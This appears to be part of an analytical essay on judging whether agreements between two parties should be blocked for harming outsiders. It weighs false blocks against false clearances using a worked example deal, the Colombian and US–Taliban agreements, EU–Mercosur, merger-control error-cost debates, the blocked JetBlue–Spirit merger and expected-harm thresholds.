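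The benefits of the same ceasefire were large. In *The Aftermath of Peace*, Albarrán, Robles and Sanz-de-Galdeano (2025) compared displacement from municipalities with and without earlier FARC violence. They defined severe displacement as a rate in the top tenth of those recorded in 2011–2014. Before the ceasefire, a municipality with FARC violence had a 40.7% chance of severe displacement in a given year. The ceasefire cut this by 20.9 percentage points, or about half. The data include some 145 such municipalities, so about 30 fewer had severe displacement each year. Other studies they review found that fewer children dropped out of school and more firms opened in areas the FARC had affected, but also that deforestation increased.

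No one has put all these effects on a single scale, but on the available numbers, it looks like a screener should have cleared the ceasefire, even with full knowledge of the killings. Within a year of the final 2016 agreement, Colombia's homicide rate was at its lowest since 1975. The evidence on killings is a stronger argument for sending police and judges into the abandoned areas than for blocking the ceasefire.

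The Colombian pattern may be fairly common. *Spoilers at the table*, a conference paper on attacks on civilians during peace processes, links partial agreements to about 13% more violence against civilians. This is a correlation, and negotiators may settle for partial agreements in the conflicts that are hardest to end, where civilians would have been in more danger anyway.

### The US–Taliban agreement

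The Afghan government was the outsider to the February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. The Taliban had refused to negotiate with that government until they had dealt with the United States, so the two sides negotiated without it. The United States promised to withdraw all its forces within 14 months. The Taliban promised to stop their members from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States or its allies, and to open talks with the Afghan government. Those talks made little progress, and the government fell when the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021.

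*Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) that drew on more than 80 interviews, lists the government's exclusion from the talks as one of six causes. Exclusion damaged the government's credibility, and the agreement emboldened the Taliban to seek a military victory. Several of the other causes lay within the government, including corruption and President Ashraf Ghani's reliance on a small circle of loyalists.

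SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) explains how the agreement weakened the army. Soldiers who had counted on American support felt abandoned. The United States also cut back the airstrikes that had kept the Taliban in check. It carried out 7,423 in 2019, or about 620 a month. According to VOA, there were 1,631 in 2020, almost half of them in the two months before the agreement, which leaves a little over 80 a month for the rest of the year.

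This is convincing evidence that the agreement harmed the Afghan government, but it doesn't establish how much of the collapse the agreement caused. SIGAR also identified eight older weaknesses that had left the army vulnerable. The Afghan air force, for example, was not expected to manage without foreign help until at least 2030. The Defense and State Departments also denied the investigators interviews with staff and mostly declined to answer their requests for information, which limited the evidence they could gather. The Defense Department later disputed some of the conclusions.

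The no-deal baseline is even less certain. In its interim report, SIGAR called the US decision to withdraw the largest factor in the army's collapse, as Klehm (2022) noted in *SIGAR Releases Interim Report on Collapse of Afghan Security Forces*. But SIGAR treated the 2020 agreement and President Biden's withdrawal announcement of April 2021 as two steps in one decision. If the United States would have left anyway, the agreement is to blame only for making the collapse faster or more likely. If American forces would have stayed, the war would have gone on, with more deaths on all sides. SIGAR did not compare the collapse with either alternative, or weigh it against what the United States gained by leaving, so its findings cannot settle whether the agreement was a false clearance.

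### The EU–Mercosur trade agreement

Wrongly blocking a deal usually does less harm in trade than in war. One example is the agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil and Argentina. In *An update on the economic, sustainability and regulatory effects*, a study for the European Parliament, Hagemajer and colleagues describe the expected macroeconomic effects as "positive albeit moderate", with most of the gains going to EU industry.

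The possible harm to outsiders is mainly environmental. If the agreement increases South American exports of beef and other farm goods, farmers may clear more forest, which would hurt people who depend on the forest and add to climate change. Hagemajer and colleagues think the risk has fallen considerably since 2019 because the EU has tightened its rules against products linked to deforestation, and because deforestation and carbon emissions in the Mercosur countries have declined. They conclude that the benefits of the agreement appear to outweigh the remaining risks.

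The decline in deforestation only weakly supports that conclusion. It shows that less forest would now be cleared without the agreement, but the agreement's harm is the extra clearing it causes. Suppose farmers would once have cleared 100 square kilometres without the agreement and would now clear 60. If the agreement adds 10 in either case, its harm has not changed.

The EU rules are more relevant because they discourage the extra clearing itself. But ranchers could send beef from old pasture to Europe and sell beef from newly cleared land elsewhere. The EU could also relax the rules later without renegotiating the agreement, because the two are separate.

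### Size, reversibility and who bears the loss

Three features of a deal determine which mistake is worse, and the first is the size of the gain and of the possible harm. In deal D, a false clearance loses three times as much as a false block. If the gain were 30 units and C's possible loss were still 40, that ratio would reverse. A false block would lose 30 units and a false clearance 10, and the break-even probability would be 0.75. A deal that would end a very deadly war can therefore be worth clearing even when harm to an outsider is more likely than not, while a small chance of severe harm can be enough reason to block a trade agreement with moderate gains.

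A mistake does less harm if it can be reversed. If D's gain arrived evenly over five years and the parties signed after a one-year delay, a false block would lose 2 units instead of 10. Exporters can usually survive another year of tariffs, but in a war people die during the delay, and the parties may never resume negotiations. Mistaken clearances vary just as much in how easily they can be reversed. A government can restore a tariff within months, but a cleared forest takes decades to regrow. The last stage of the Afghan government's collapse took ten days, and nobody has been able to reverse it. Approving a deal in stages can make some of these mistakes easier to correct.

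Adding up units also hides who bears the loss. If D leads to an attack on C, the parties' entire gain of 10 would cover only a quarter of C's loss. The same shock can also hurt one country more than another, as Abdel-Latif and colleagues found for states with weak governments or tight budgets. A screener might therefore count C's losses double, which would raise the net loss from a false clearance from 30 to 70.

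The usual reason for giving extra weight to C is that C took no part in the negotiations. But neither did many people inside the warring states, including the Colombian villagers who would have had to flee if the war had continued. A screener who gives C extra weight for this reason should give it to them too. If all of D's gain went to such people, doubling the weight of both C's loss and D's gain would bring the break-even probability back to 0.25.

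## Why a screen's error rates stay unknown

A false block of deal D loses 10 units and a false clearance loses 30. Whether a screener does any good over many deals also depends on how often it makes each mistake and on what share of the deals it sees are harmful, meaning they would do more harm than good. Nobody can calculate these rates from the record of past deals, because nobody can observe what a blocked deal would have done.

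### When a screen is worth having

Let π be the share of proposed deals that are harmful. The detection rate, s, is the share of harmful deals that the screen flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless deals that it flags by mistake. Suppose the screener blocks every flagged deal and clears the rest, and every deal has the same stakes as D. Compared with clearing everything, the screener saves 30 units on each harmful deal it stops and gives up 10 on each harmless one. Averaged over all proposals, the saving is π × s × 30 and the loss is (1 − π) × f × 10, so the screen beats clearing everything if

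s/f > (1 − π) × 10 / (π × 30).

The left-hand side is how many times likelier the screen is to flag a harmful deal than a harmless one. If 20% of deals are harmful, the ratio must exceed 1.33. If 5% are harmful, it must exceed 6.33. A screen that catches 60% of harmful deals and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones has a ratio of 3, so it passes in one case and fails in the other:

| Per 100 proposed deals | 20 harmful | 5 harmful |
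|---|---|---|
| Harmful deals blocked | 12 | 3 |
| Harmless deals blocked | 16 | 19 |
| Units saved | 360 | 90 |
| Units given up | 160 | 190 |
| Net effect of the screen | +200 | −100 |

This screen breaks even when π, the share of deals that are harmful, is 10%. Even a screener who knew the screen's exact accuracy would need to know π to within a few percentage points to decide whether to use it.

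When π reaches 0.25, the required ratio falls to 1, which a coin toss achieves. Above 0.25, the average deal does harm, so blocking deals at random is better than clearing them all, and the screen should instead be compared with a ban on all deals. The screen in the table does better than a ban if fewer than 40% of deals are harmful.

### What the record can show

Suppose a committee has handled 100 deals. It cleared 70, of which 14 proved harmful, and it blocked 30. Anywhere from none to all of those 30 would have done harm, and each possibility implies different error rates:

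| Blocked deals that would have been harmful | Harmful share of all 100 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net effect of blocking (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0% | 35% | −300 |
| 6 | 20% | 30% | 30% | −60 |
| 8 | 22% | 36% | 28% | +20 |
| 30 | 44% | 68% | 0% | +900 |

The committee may have lost 300 units or saved 900, and its records fit either result. All three rates depend on how many of the blocked deals would have been harmful, which is unknown, so the rates move together. If the detection rate is as high as it can be, for example, there are no false alarms. Blocking did more good than harm if more than a quarter of the blocked deals would have been harmful, which matches D's break-even probability of 0.25.

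Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range without fixing its value. The econometrician Charles Manski developed much of the theory and reviews it for philosophers in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). To handle missing outcomes, he first splits the total into an observed and an unobserved part. Here the committee cleared 70% of all deals and 20% of those were harmful, so the overall harmful share is 0.2 × 0.7 + u × 0.3, where u is the unknown harmful share of blocked deals. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall share is between 0.14 and 0.44.

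The width of that range, 0.30, is the share of deals that the committee blocked. A committee that blocks half of all proposals therefore knows less about them than one that blocks a tenth. A longer record does not narrow the range, which would still run from 14% to 44% with 10,000 deals in the same proportions. Manski distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows.

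Real ranges would be wider still, because even when a deal is cleared, it can be hard to tell whether it did more harm than good, as with the US–Taliban agreement.

### Assumptions and data that would narrow the range

Applying the 20% harm rate among cleared deals to the blocked ones, which would make six of them harmful, requires assuming that the data are missing at random. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. For a screen it is close to absurd, because it makes the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equal, at 30% each, which would mean that the screen is no better than chance at identifying harmful deals.

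A weaker assumption is that blocked deals were at least as likely to be harmful as cleared ones. The detection rate then lies between 30% and 68% and the false-alarm rate between 0% and 30%. The net effect still ranges from −60 to +900 units, so the committee could not be sure that its work was worthwhile. Even this assumption could be wrong, for example if the committee blocks deals because it dislikes the governments involved. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

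Comparing the records of several decision-makers can narrow the range of possible values. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients are alike, the true chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6.

The same method works for committees. Suppose a second, more lenient committee also handles 100 deals. It blocks 10, and 24 of the 90 it clears prove harmful, so between 24% and 34% of its deals are harmful. If the first committee's deals come from the same pool, between 10 and 20 of the 30 it blocked would have been harmful. The first committee's detection rate is then between 42% and 59%, its false-alarm rate between 15% and 26%, and its net effect between +100 and +500 units, so its blocking did more good than harm. This conclusion depends on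 the two committees receiving similar deals, which is most believable if deals are assigned by lot, because parties free to choose would take their harmful deals to the lenient committee.

A bolder remedy is to clear some flagged deals at random. If the committee cleared 10 of its 30 flagged deals and six proved harmful, its best estimate would be that 60% of all 30 are harmful. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%, which only just excludes the break-even value of 25%. The experiment would also have caused a net loss of 140 units. Few people would accept it where the harm is a war, though a short trial of a deal might provide some of the same information at less risk.

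### Error costs in merger control

Merger control is the best-studied example of screening two-party deals for harm to others. When two firms agree to merge, an agency or a court decides whether to block the merger on the grounds that their customers would pay more. Antitrust lawyers call wrongly blocking a merger a false positive and wrongly clearing one a false negative. They have argued for more than forty years about which error is worse, largely because the record cannot settle the question.

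Both sides start from the error-cost framework. As Manne explains in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, wanted the law to minimise the sum of three costs: harmful practices that escape, beneficial practices that the law condemns or deters, and the expense of the legal system. The sum gives no extra weight to either kind of error.

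*The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) argues that courts should lean towards letting firms proceed, because the harm from wrongly condemning a useful practice can last longer than the harm from wrongly tolerating a monopoly. A condemnation becomes a precedent, so other firms abandon the practice too, and its benefits may never return. When a court tolerates a monopoly, high prices eventually attract new competitors and the harm fades.

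For deal D, this is a claim about how long C's loss lasts. Suppose C would lose 4 units a year for ten years, but competition ends the harm after four. C's total loss falls from 40 units to 16, the net loss from a false clearance falls from 30 units to 6, and the break-even probability rises from 0.25 to 10/16, or 0.625. If competitors never arrive, the break-even probability stays at 0.25.

Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, think the argument is sound but concede that it is very difficult to test empirically. They also stress its influence, counting at least fourteen US Supreme Court justices who have voted for decisions that treat false positives as the worse error. Those votes show that the argument has succeeded in court, but they don't show that it is correct, because judges can't observe the missing outcomes any better than economists can.

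Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts the error-cost framework and grants that the strict rules before the 1980s probably discouraged some efficient conduct. But he argues that conservatives now bias this neutral framework against enforcement by assuming that markets correct themselves and that bad precedents outlast market power. Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, goes further, arguing that empirical research increasingly shows that US merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s, and that the bias survives mainly because firms that profit from weak enforcement promote it.

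Easterbrook did cite some evidence from share prices about mergers that the authorities had attacked. Rival firms' shares should rise if a merger will raise prices across the industry, because rivals gain too, and fall if it will make the merged firm more efficient, because rivals then face tougher competition. The studies he cited found falls more often than rises, and he concluded that most suits against mergers had attacked beneficial ones.

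This ingenious method replaces the missing outcomes with investors' forecasts. Rivals' shares might also fall because investors expect the merged firm to drive those rivals out of business, which could hurt customers later. A screener of treaties could look for similar signals, such as a fall in the price of C's government bonds when the parties announce a deal. But the fall would show what investors feared, and they may know no more about the parties' intentions than the screener does.

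Manne argues for caution on different grounds. When a business practice is new, he writes, courts virtually never know how likely it is to be harmful, and they cannot know the size of the harm or benefit either. That is as good a reason to distrust a confident clearance as a confident block. It supports clearing only if false blocks do more harm than false clearances, which is the disputed assumption.

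Easterbrook argued that courts do more harm by wrongly condemning a business practice than by wrongly allowing one, because new competitors can erode a monopoly while a mistaken precedent binds later cases. These reasons are weaker for treaties. Competition doesn't reverse an invasion, and a committee that blocks one ceasefire need not treat that decision as binding on the next. But a blocked peace deal may never be revived, so permanence can be a reason to allow a deal as well as a reason to block it.

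### The blocked merger of JetBlue and Spirit

The dispute over the American budget carrier Spirit Airlines depends heavily on what would have happened if its merger with JetBlue had gone ahead, which nobody could observe. *Written Testimony of Kristian Stout* (2026) gives the chronology. Spirit agreed to merge with Frontier, another low-cost airline, in February 2022, but JetBlue outbid Frontier and signed its own agreement that July. The Justice Department sued in March 2023, and federal judge William Young blocked the JetBlue merger on 16 January 2024. Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November and again in August 2025, and it stopped flying on 2 May 2026.

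Critics saw this as a clear false block. Truth on the Market's *False Positives, Real Casualties* points out that the government sued to preserve a low-fare competitor, which then vanished. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Aviation Antitrust* (2026), Representative Jim Jordan argued at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that a combined airline with about 10% of the domestic market would have put more pressure on the four largest carriers. Stout notes that Judge Young had already found that a larger JetBlue would compete harder with those four, but the law did not let that benefit offset the harm on the routes Spirit served.

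The economist Nancy Rose, a former Justice Department official, drew the opposite conclusion at the same hearing. In *Testimony of Professor Nancy L. Rose*, Rose (2026) argued that the merger would have ended Spirit's low fares immediately, because JetBlue planned to remove seats from Spirit's planes and assumed fare increases of 30% in its financial model. She argued that blocking the merger preserved those fares for at least two more years, and she blamed Spirit's final collapse on the jump in fuel prices during the Iran war. Spirit had agreed to a restructuring plan with its bondholders in March 2026, weeks before it shut down.

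A third possibility, which supports neither side, is that JetBlue could have bought Spirit and paid its shareholders, but the planes and pilots might not have kept flying. View from the Wing's *Spirit Airlines Didn’t Die Because Biden Blocked The JetBlue Merger* notes that JetBlue had itself lost money for six years and was cutting routes and planned aircraft.

The three readings differ on how large a yearly benefit the merger would have brought through stronger competition with the big four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Spirit's low fares were worth 10 units a year to travellers and that the merger would have ended them at once. Spirit flew for about 2.3 years after the ruling, so blocking the merger preserved about 23 units. Over ten years, the merger would have been worth more only if its yearly benefit exceeded 2.3 units. Jordan's account implies a benefit above that, and a shrinking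 JetBlue implies one near zero. Spirit's collapse is not evidence of the size of this benefit, because it happened without the merger.

The collapse does bear on how well the court judged Spirit's prospects. Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the court treated a fragile airline as a lasting competitor, although the trial record showed an expected loss of $467 million for 2023 and no profit since 2019. He wants courts to weigh the probability that such a firm will still matter in five to ten years, but he does not claim that the judge should have approved the merger. If the judge had put even odds on Spirit lasting two years or ten, its expected life would have been six years and the expected value of blocking 60 units. Even if the merger had been expected to yield 4 units a year, or 40 in all, blocking it would have been the better decision, though it would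 still have turned out badly.

Rose replies that Spirit's executives testified that they had a plan to return to profit, and that the airlines never argued in court that Spirit was a failing firm. Its shares also still traded at roughly $8 after the ruling, down from between $14 and $17 during the trial, which suggests that investors expected it to survive for a while. She also warns that nobody can forecast a company's fortunes well even a few years ahead, so a rule that required proof of survival could let through most harmful mergers. Stout is right that probabilities are better than a yes-or-no test of failure, but someone has to estimate them, and Rose's doubts about forecasting apply to those estimates too.

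A bid can also change the firm that the court is trying to protect. Rose thinks the 19-month wait for the merger probably weakened Spirit by distracting managers and driving away talent. If so, Spirit was worse off after the block than it would have been if JetBlue had never bid. The earlier agreement with Frontier might have led to a third outcome. The block should be judged against the merger, since by 2024 the judge could not undo the bid.

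The RealClearMarkets opinion article *Spirit Airlines Is Gone. The Bureaucrats Who Killed It Aren't* (2026) suggests requiring officials who want to block a merger to record what they expect the market to look like three years later if they succeed. If they do block it, anyone could later compare that forecast with the actual market. A treaty committee could similarly state the chance that fighting will continue if it blocks a ceasefire. But after a block, no one could test its forecast of what the ceasefire would have done to C.

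### Audits of false alarms

Researchers sometimes check how many old warnings came true. *Doomsday Mergers*, by Albrecht, Auer and colleagues, examines high-profile mergers that critics had urged the authorities to stop. Studying mergers that went ahead is useful because their outcomes can be compared with the warnings. But the authorities choose which mergers go ahead, and if they have any skill, they stop the worst ones.

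The resulting bias can be large. Suppose critics warn that 50 mergers will be harmful. The authorities block 20, of which 18 would have been harmful, and clear 30, of which six prove harmful. An auditor who studies only the cleared mergers finds that 24 of 30 warnings were false, or 80%. Including the two false warnings about blocked mergers, the true rate is 26 of 50, or 52%. Such an audit can discredit particular predictions and the people who keep making them, but it overstates how often warnings are false unless the authorities block mergers at random.

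Studying the mergers that regulators fought brings back the original problem. *False Positives, Real Casualties*, by the law professor Jonathan Barnett, examines four such cases, which the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Antitrust Analysis from Professor Jonathan Barnett on Recent Cases* lists as JetBlue–Spirit, Illumina–Grail, Amazon–iRobot and Qualcomm–Autotalks. Barnett concludes that several recent challenges destroyed a great deal of value without clearly improving competition. But researchers can see only the losses that follow a challenge, not the price rises it may have prevented. Four cases are also too few to give a false-alarm rate, even if every challenge was a mistake.

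### How applicants respond to the rule

Changing the screening rule changes π, because parties decide whether to propose a deal partly by guessing what the screener will do. We have treated π as fixed until now.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov has used this idea to explain how strict an approval test should be. If the parties know that their deal harms outsiders, proposing it is worthwhile only if the chance of wrongful clearance, multiplied by what they would gain, exceeds the cost of proposing it. If D's parties collect the whole gain of 10 units and spend 2 on negotiating and submitting the deal, they need a chance above 0.2. They would therefore propose it under a screen that catches 60% of harmful deals, which leaves them a chance of 0.4, but not under one that catches 85%, which leaves 0.15.

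Deterrence can make a useful screen look worthless. Suppose there are 100 possible deals, 20 of them harmful, and a screen catches 85% of harmful deals but also flags 40% of harmless ones. The parties to the harmful deals give up. The parties to the other 80 still apply, since a 60% chance of gaining 10 units is worth 2 units after expenses, and the screener blocks 32 of those deals. An auditor who somehow learned that all 80 deals, cleared or blocked, were harmless would want to abolish the screen. But without it, the 20 harmful deals would return and cause a loss of 600 units, while the 32 released deals would bring in only 320.

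Baker makes the same point with a fire hydrant. If the penalty for parking in front of one were severe enough, nobody would do it, so no court would ever wrongly convict a driver. But a doctor rushing to save a life would also drive on to find another space, and court statistics would not record that loss. Joshua Wright, on the other side of the antitrust dispute, complains of the same problem in *More on Error Costs* (2009). People tell him that false positives cannot matter because the government brings so few monopolisation cases, but he argues that the harm extends well beyond the single practice that a court condemns.

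In the Spirit case, applicants made this calculation in public. In May 2022 Spirit's board urged shareholders to reject JetBlue's offer because it saw no realistic chance that the merger would be approved. Rose recounts that the board also said the $1.83 a share JetBlue offered to pay if regulators stopped the deal would not cover the damage from a long wait. JetBlue kept raising its bid until the shareholders accepted the risk, which shows that a high enough bid can outweigh poor odds of clearance.

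Baker notes that more false alarms can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because firms then gain less from staying within the law. Suppose D's parties could protect C completely by giving up 3 of their 10 units. With a screen that catches 60% of harmful deals and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, the safe version is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 to them and the harmful version 0.4 × 10 = 4, so they protect C. If the false-alarm rate rises to 50%, the safe version is worth only 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, which is less than 4, so they submit the harmful one.

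Deterrence is probably stronger for trade deals than for peace deals. Governments ending a war may gain so much that the burden of making a proposal hardly matters. If that burden were 0.1 units for D instead of 2, the screen would have to catch more than 99% of harmful deals to deter the parties. These governments may also not know that their deal is harmful, since whether C comes under attack could depend on a government that has not yet taken office. In that case, they could not selectively withhold harmful deals, and a stricter screen would discourage harmful and harmless deals alike.

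## Expected-harm thresholds

A committee has to decide on each deal even though it will never learn its error rates. The most direct rule is to block a deal if its expected harm exceeds a threshold. To calculate expected harm, the screener lists the ways the deal could hurt outsiders, estimates the size and probability of each harm, multiplies the two, and adds up the products.

Deal D has only one item on its list, but a real deal would have several. Suppose D also had a 0.30 chance of reducing C's trade by 5 units, and a 0.05 chance of sending refugees to another neighbour, a harm of 10 units. These would add 1.5 and 0.5 units to the original 6, for a total of 8. The screener can add the items even if the harms tend to occur together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. But the trade that C would lose in an attack may already be part of the 40 units, in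 which case the screener would be counting it twice. The total also leaves out any harm that nobody thought of.

### Three thresholds

Under a net test, the screener blocks a deal if its expected harm exceeds its gain. Deal D passes at the point forecast because its harm of 6 is less than its gain of 10.

Under a fixed cap, the screener blocks any deal whose expected harm exceeds a set amount, whatever the gain. With a cap of 5, D fails, and it would still fail if its gain were 100. The screener doesn't have to estimate the gain, which the parties have reason to exaggerate. But a cap can also be the more lenient test. A trade deal with a gain of 1 and an expected harm of 4 would pass, even though its expected harm exceeds its gain.

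A weighted test multiplies the expected harm by some factor before comparing it with the gain. Counting C's losses double, for example, lowers D's break-even probability to 0.125, so the deal fails. The cap of 5 gives the same figure (5/40) at D's current gain. If the gain were 30 units, the break-even probability would rise to 0.375 under the weighted test, and D would pass, but it would stay at 0.125 under the cap.

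| Test | Block D if the probability of harm exceeds | Verdict at 0.15 | Verdict at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 0.25 | Clear | Block |
| Cap of 5 | 0.125 | Block | Block |
| C's losses count double | 0.125 | Block | Block |
| More likely than not | 0.50 | Clear | Clear |

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a similar weighted test in medicine, under which a doctor treats a patient only if the chance that the treatment saves the patient is more than (1 + λ) times the chance that it kills someone who would otherwise have recovered. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary comparison, and setting it to 1 counts harm double. This rule weights the net loss. A screener who did the same with D would double the net loss of 30 units instead of C's loss of 40, and the break-even probability would be 10/70, or about 0.14. D would still fail, but only narrowly, so a weighted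 test has to specify which loss it multiplies.

### More likely than not

The test in the last row of the table ignores the size of the harm. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses it in the second, in-depth phase of a merger investigation, when it must decide whether a substantial loss of competition is more likely than not (*Merger Assessment Guidelines*, 2026). A screener who applied this "balance of probabilities" test to an attack on C would clear D even at a probability of 0.40, where the expected harm is 16 units and the gain is 10, and would still clear it if C stood to lose 4,000 units.

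The CMA uses a lower threshold to decide which mergers to investigate in depth. A "realistic prospect" of harm is enough, and its probability can be well below 50% as long as it is more than fanciful. Under this two-stage system, D would probably get a full investigation and then pass.

In March 2019 an expert panel led by the economist Jason Furman advised the British government to change the test for mergers that might remove a future competitor. The panel worried that large technology companies were buying start-ups that could have grown into rivals. It proposed a "balance of harms" test, which weighs the size of each possible effect as well as its likelihood.

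*Rebalancing the scales*, by the economic consultancy Frontier Economics, illustrates the idea with two invented mergers. Merger A has a 60% chance of costing each consumer €10, and Merger B has a 10% chance of costing each consumer €100. Under the existing test, the authority can block only A. The expected harm per consumer is €6 for A and €10 for B, however, so a balance-of-harms test could justify blocking both.

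The OECD's 2020 background note *Start-ups, Killer Acquisitions and Merger Control* supports the change. It cites a review of past British decisions, which found evidence that Instagram and the navigation app Waze had been growing steadily before larger companies bought them. The authorities had dismissed this evidence mainly because the growth might not continue. The note also warns that agencies might keep the old test and inflate their probabilities to get the result they want. A screener who wanted to stop D at 0.40 would have a reason to report 0.51, and the record of forecasts would then be useless for checking accuracy.

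The CMA feared that the proposal would lead to many more interventions in traditional industries and "a fundamental shift in merger policy". Cabral's 2023 version of *Big Tech Acquisitions* notes that Britain did not adopt it. The September 2026 guidelines keep the 50% test and state that the CMA will not normally quantify the expected harm to customers.

Merger control differs from the net test in whose gains it counts. The CMA is concerned with consumers, so extra profit for the merging firms does not offset higher prices. A treaty committee that copied this approach would ignore D's gain of 10, because it goes to the parties. Any risk to C would then block the deal, unless other outsiders benefited. If ending the war spared other neighbours 2 units of damage, the break-even probability would be 2/40, or 0.05.

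### The median and the mean

Furman's panel believed that its balance-of-harms test would only add to the mergers the authority could block. Spiegel proved in *The balance of probabilities vs. the balance of harms in merger control* (2025) that the test could also prevent the authority from blocking some mergers it could otherwise block. He defines a merger's effect as the outcome with the merger minus the outcome without it. An effect that is more likely than not to be negative has a negative median, so the balance of probabilities is a test of the median effect, while the balance of harms is a test of the mean. Both tests take account of the whole range of outcomes.

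If a deal has a small chance of a very bad result, the mean is below the median and the balance of harms is stricter than the balance of probabilities. At a probability of 0.40, for example, D has a median gain of 10 units but a mean loss of 6. The balance of harms is more lenient for a long-shot peace deal with a 60% chance of collapsing, which would leave the world 5 units worse off, and a 40% chance of holding, for a net gain of 40. The median result is a loss of 5, so the deal fails the balance of probabilities, but the mean is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 5 = +13, so it passes the balance of harms.

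In Spiegel's examples, two of the six firms in an industry merge. The balance of harms is the more lenient test when the authority does not know how much the merger will cut costs, and the stricter one when it does not know how efficient the target would have become on its own. But the two tests hardly ever disagree in these examples. If the cost saving is equally likely to be anything from 1 to some maximum, they give different verdicts only when that maximum is between 4.703 and 4.714. For D, by contrast, they disagree at every probability from 0.25 to 0.50. The choice between them matters much more when the possible gain and loss are very unequal, as they often are in war.

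Spiegel thinks neither test is obviously better. A screener who handles many deals and wants the best total result should use the mean, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of deals. As Frontier Economics stresses, the median test has a practical advantage because its question is simpler and more likely to be answerable from the evidence.

### How much a change of test might gain

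*Big Tech Acquisitions* (Cabral, 2022) models the balance of harms when a large technology company wants to buy a start-up that may turn out to be a rival or a useful addition to the company's products. Cabral estimates that blocking the purchase of a rival is worth $6.7 billion to consumers on average, because it preserves competition, and that clearing the purchase of a useful addition is worth $0.5 billion to them. The authority should therefore block the purchase if the chance that the start-up will turn out to be a rival exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 6.7), or about 7%. The same formula gives D's break-even probability, 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25.

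In the model, when the threshold falls from 50% to 7%, the authority blocks about 25% of mergers instead of almost none. Consumer welfare, which here counts only the benefit that start-ups add, rises by 15%, from about $454,000 to $524,000 per potential start-up.

The figure is also very sensitive to the inputs. Cabral assumed that buying a useful start-up raises the large company's value by 0.5% on average. If the true increase is 1%, the gain from changing the test almost disappears. If it is 0.1%, consumers get nearly seven times as much from start-ups under the balance of harms as under the 50% test. Cabral describes the ranking of policies as very robust, but a complete ban on acquisitions, the worst policy in his main case, does far better than the 50% test when the increase is 0.1%. The balance of harms does at least as well as the 50% test in every variation he tried. This supports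 weighing the size of a harm, but the 15% deserves little confidence.

In the model, the best threshold for a single merger may also be too strict as a general policy. Many founders hope to sell their companies, so they invest less in innovation if they expect the authority to block a sale. The balance of harms reduces the number of successful start-ups from 9.7 to 8.7 a year. A rule that took this effect into account would block only about 15% of mergers and would raise welfare by another 2%. A complete ban would cut welfare by about 35% compared with the 50% test. LSE's *New research suggests blanket bans on Big Tech acquisitions could reduce innovation* (2026) gives a similar warning based on a newer model.

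Negotiators also work to find agreements, so a committee that blocks every deal with a break-even probability similar to D's 0.26 might discourage some good proposals, especially in trade.

### Averaging over the forecast range

An expected-harm test needs a single probability, but the forecast for D is a range. The usual solution is to take a weighted average. With equal weights, the average is 0.225 and the expected harm is 9 units, so D barely passes the net test and fails the other two by a wide margin.

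When the screener averages, the width of the range doesn't affect the decision. A deal with a forecast of exactly 0.225 would get the same verdict as D, even though the screener knows much less about D. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about the expected total. People who share Ellsberg's preference for known odds will want a rule that accounts for the ambiguity, such as one based on the ends of the range.

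Averaging also depends on the ends of the range, because they determine the midpoint. If the forecasters raised the top of D's range from 0.40 to above 0.45, the average would exceed 0.25 and D would fail the net test. A committee can hardly expect forecasters to set the upper limit that precisely.

"Equal weights" also has more than one meaning. A screener could instead spread the weights evenly over the range for each of the three steps that lead to an attack on C, which was 0.37 to 0.74, assuming that all three have the same probability. Or the forecasters might express the risk as "one chance in N", with N anywhere from 2.5 to 20, and the screener could treat every value of N as equally likely. Each method starts from the same lowest and highest probabilities of harm:

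| Equal weight on | Average probability of harm | Expected harm | Net test | Cap of 5 | C's losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of harm (0.05 to 0.40) | 0.225 | 9.0 | Clear | Block | Block |
| The probability of each step (0.37 to 0.74) | 0.19 | 7.6 | Clear | Block | Block |
| N in "one chance in N" (2.5 to 20) | 0.12 | 4.8 | Clear | Clear | Clear |

The last method halves the expected harm because most values of N between 2.5 and 20 correspond to low probabilities. D then passes all three tests. Someone has to choose the scale on which the weights are equal, and that choice can reverse the verdict, so equal weights are not a neutral way to express ignorance. A committee should therefore choose its method before it sees any deals.

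### Invented probabilities

Critics of expected-harm tests object that the probabilities may be little more than guesses. Frontier Economics doubts that anyone can tell whether a small start-up has a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance of becoming a major competitor. For its Merger B, those chances would mean an expected harm of €0.10, €1 or €10 per consumer. It adds that the benefits of a merger, such as better management, may be even harder to measure than the harms.

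The OECD says agencies should publish the probabilities they use and let the merging firms and others challenge them. Researchers could then also check the forecasts later, at least for the deals that go ahead. Publishing a guess would not make it a good estimate, and an exact-looking number can make people too confident in it.

A better defence is that every verdict on D implies something about the probability of harm. A screener who clears D to get the best expected result is acting as if that probability were below 0.25, even if nobody writes this down. The calculation also requires fewer judgments. Nobody has to decide whether the true figure is 0.08 or 0.17, since both are below the break-even probability. This works well when the whole range lies on one side of 0.25, but D's range does not, so the objection is serious in this case.

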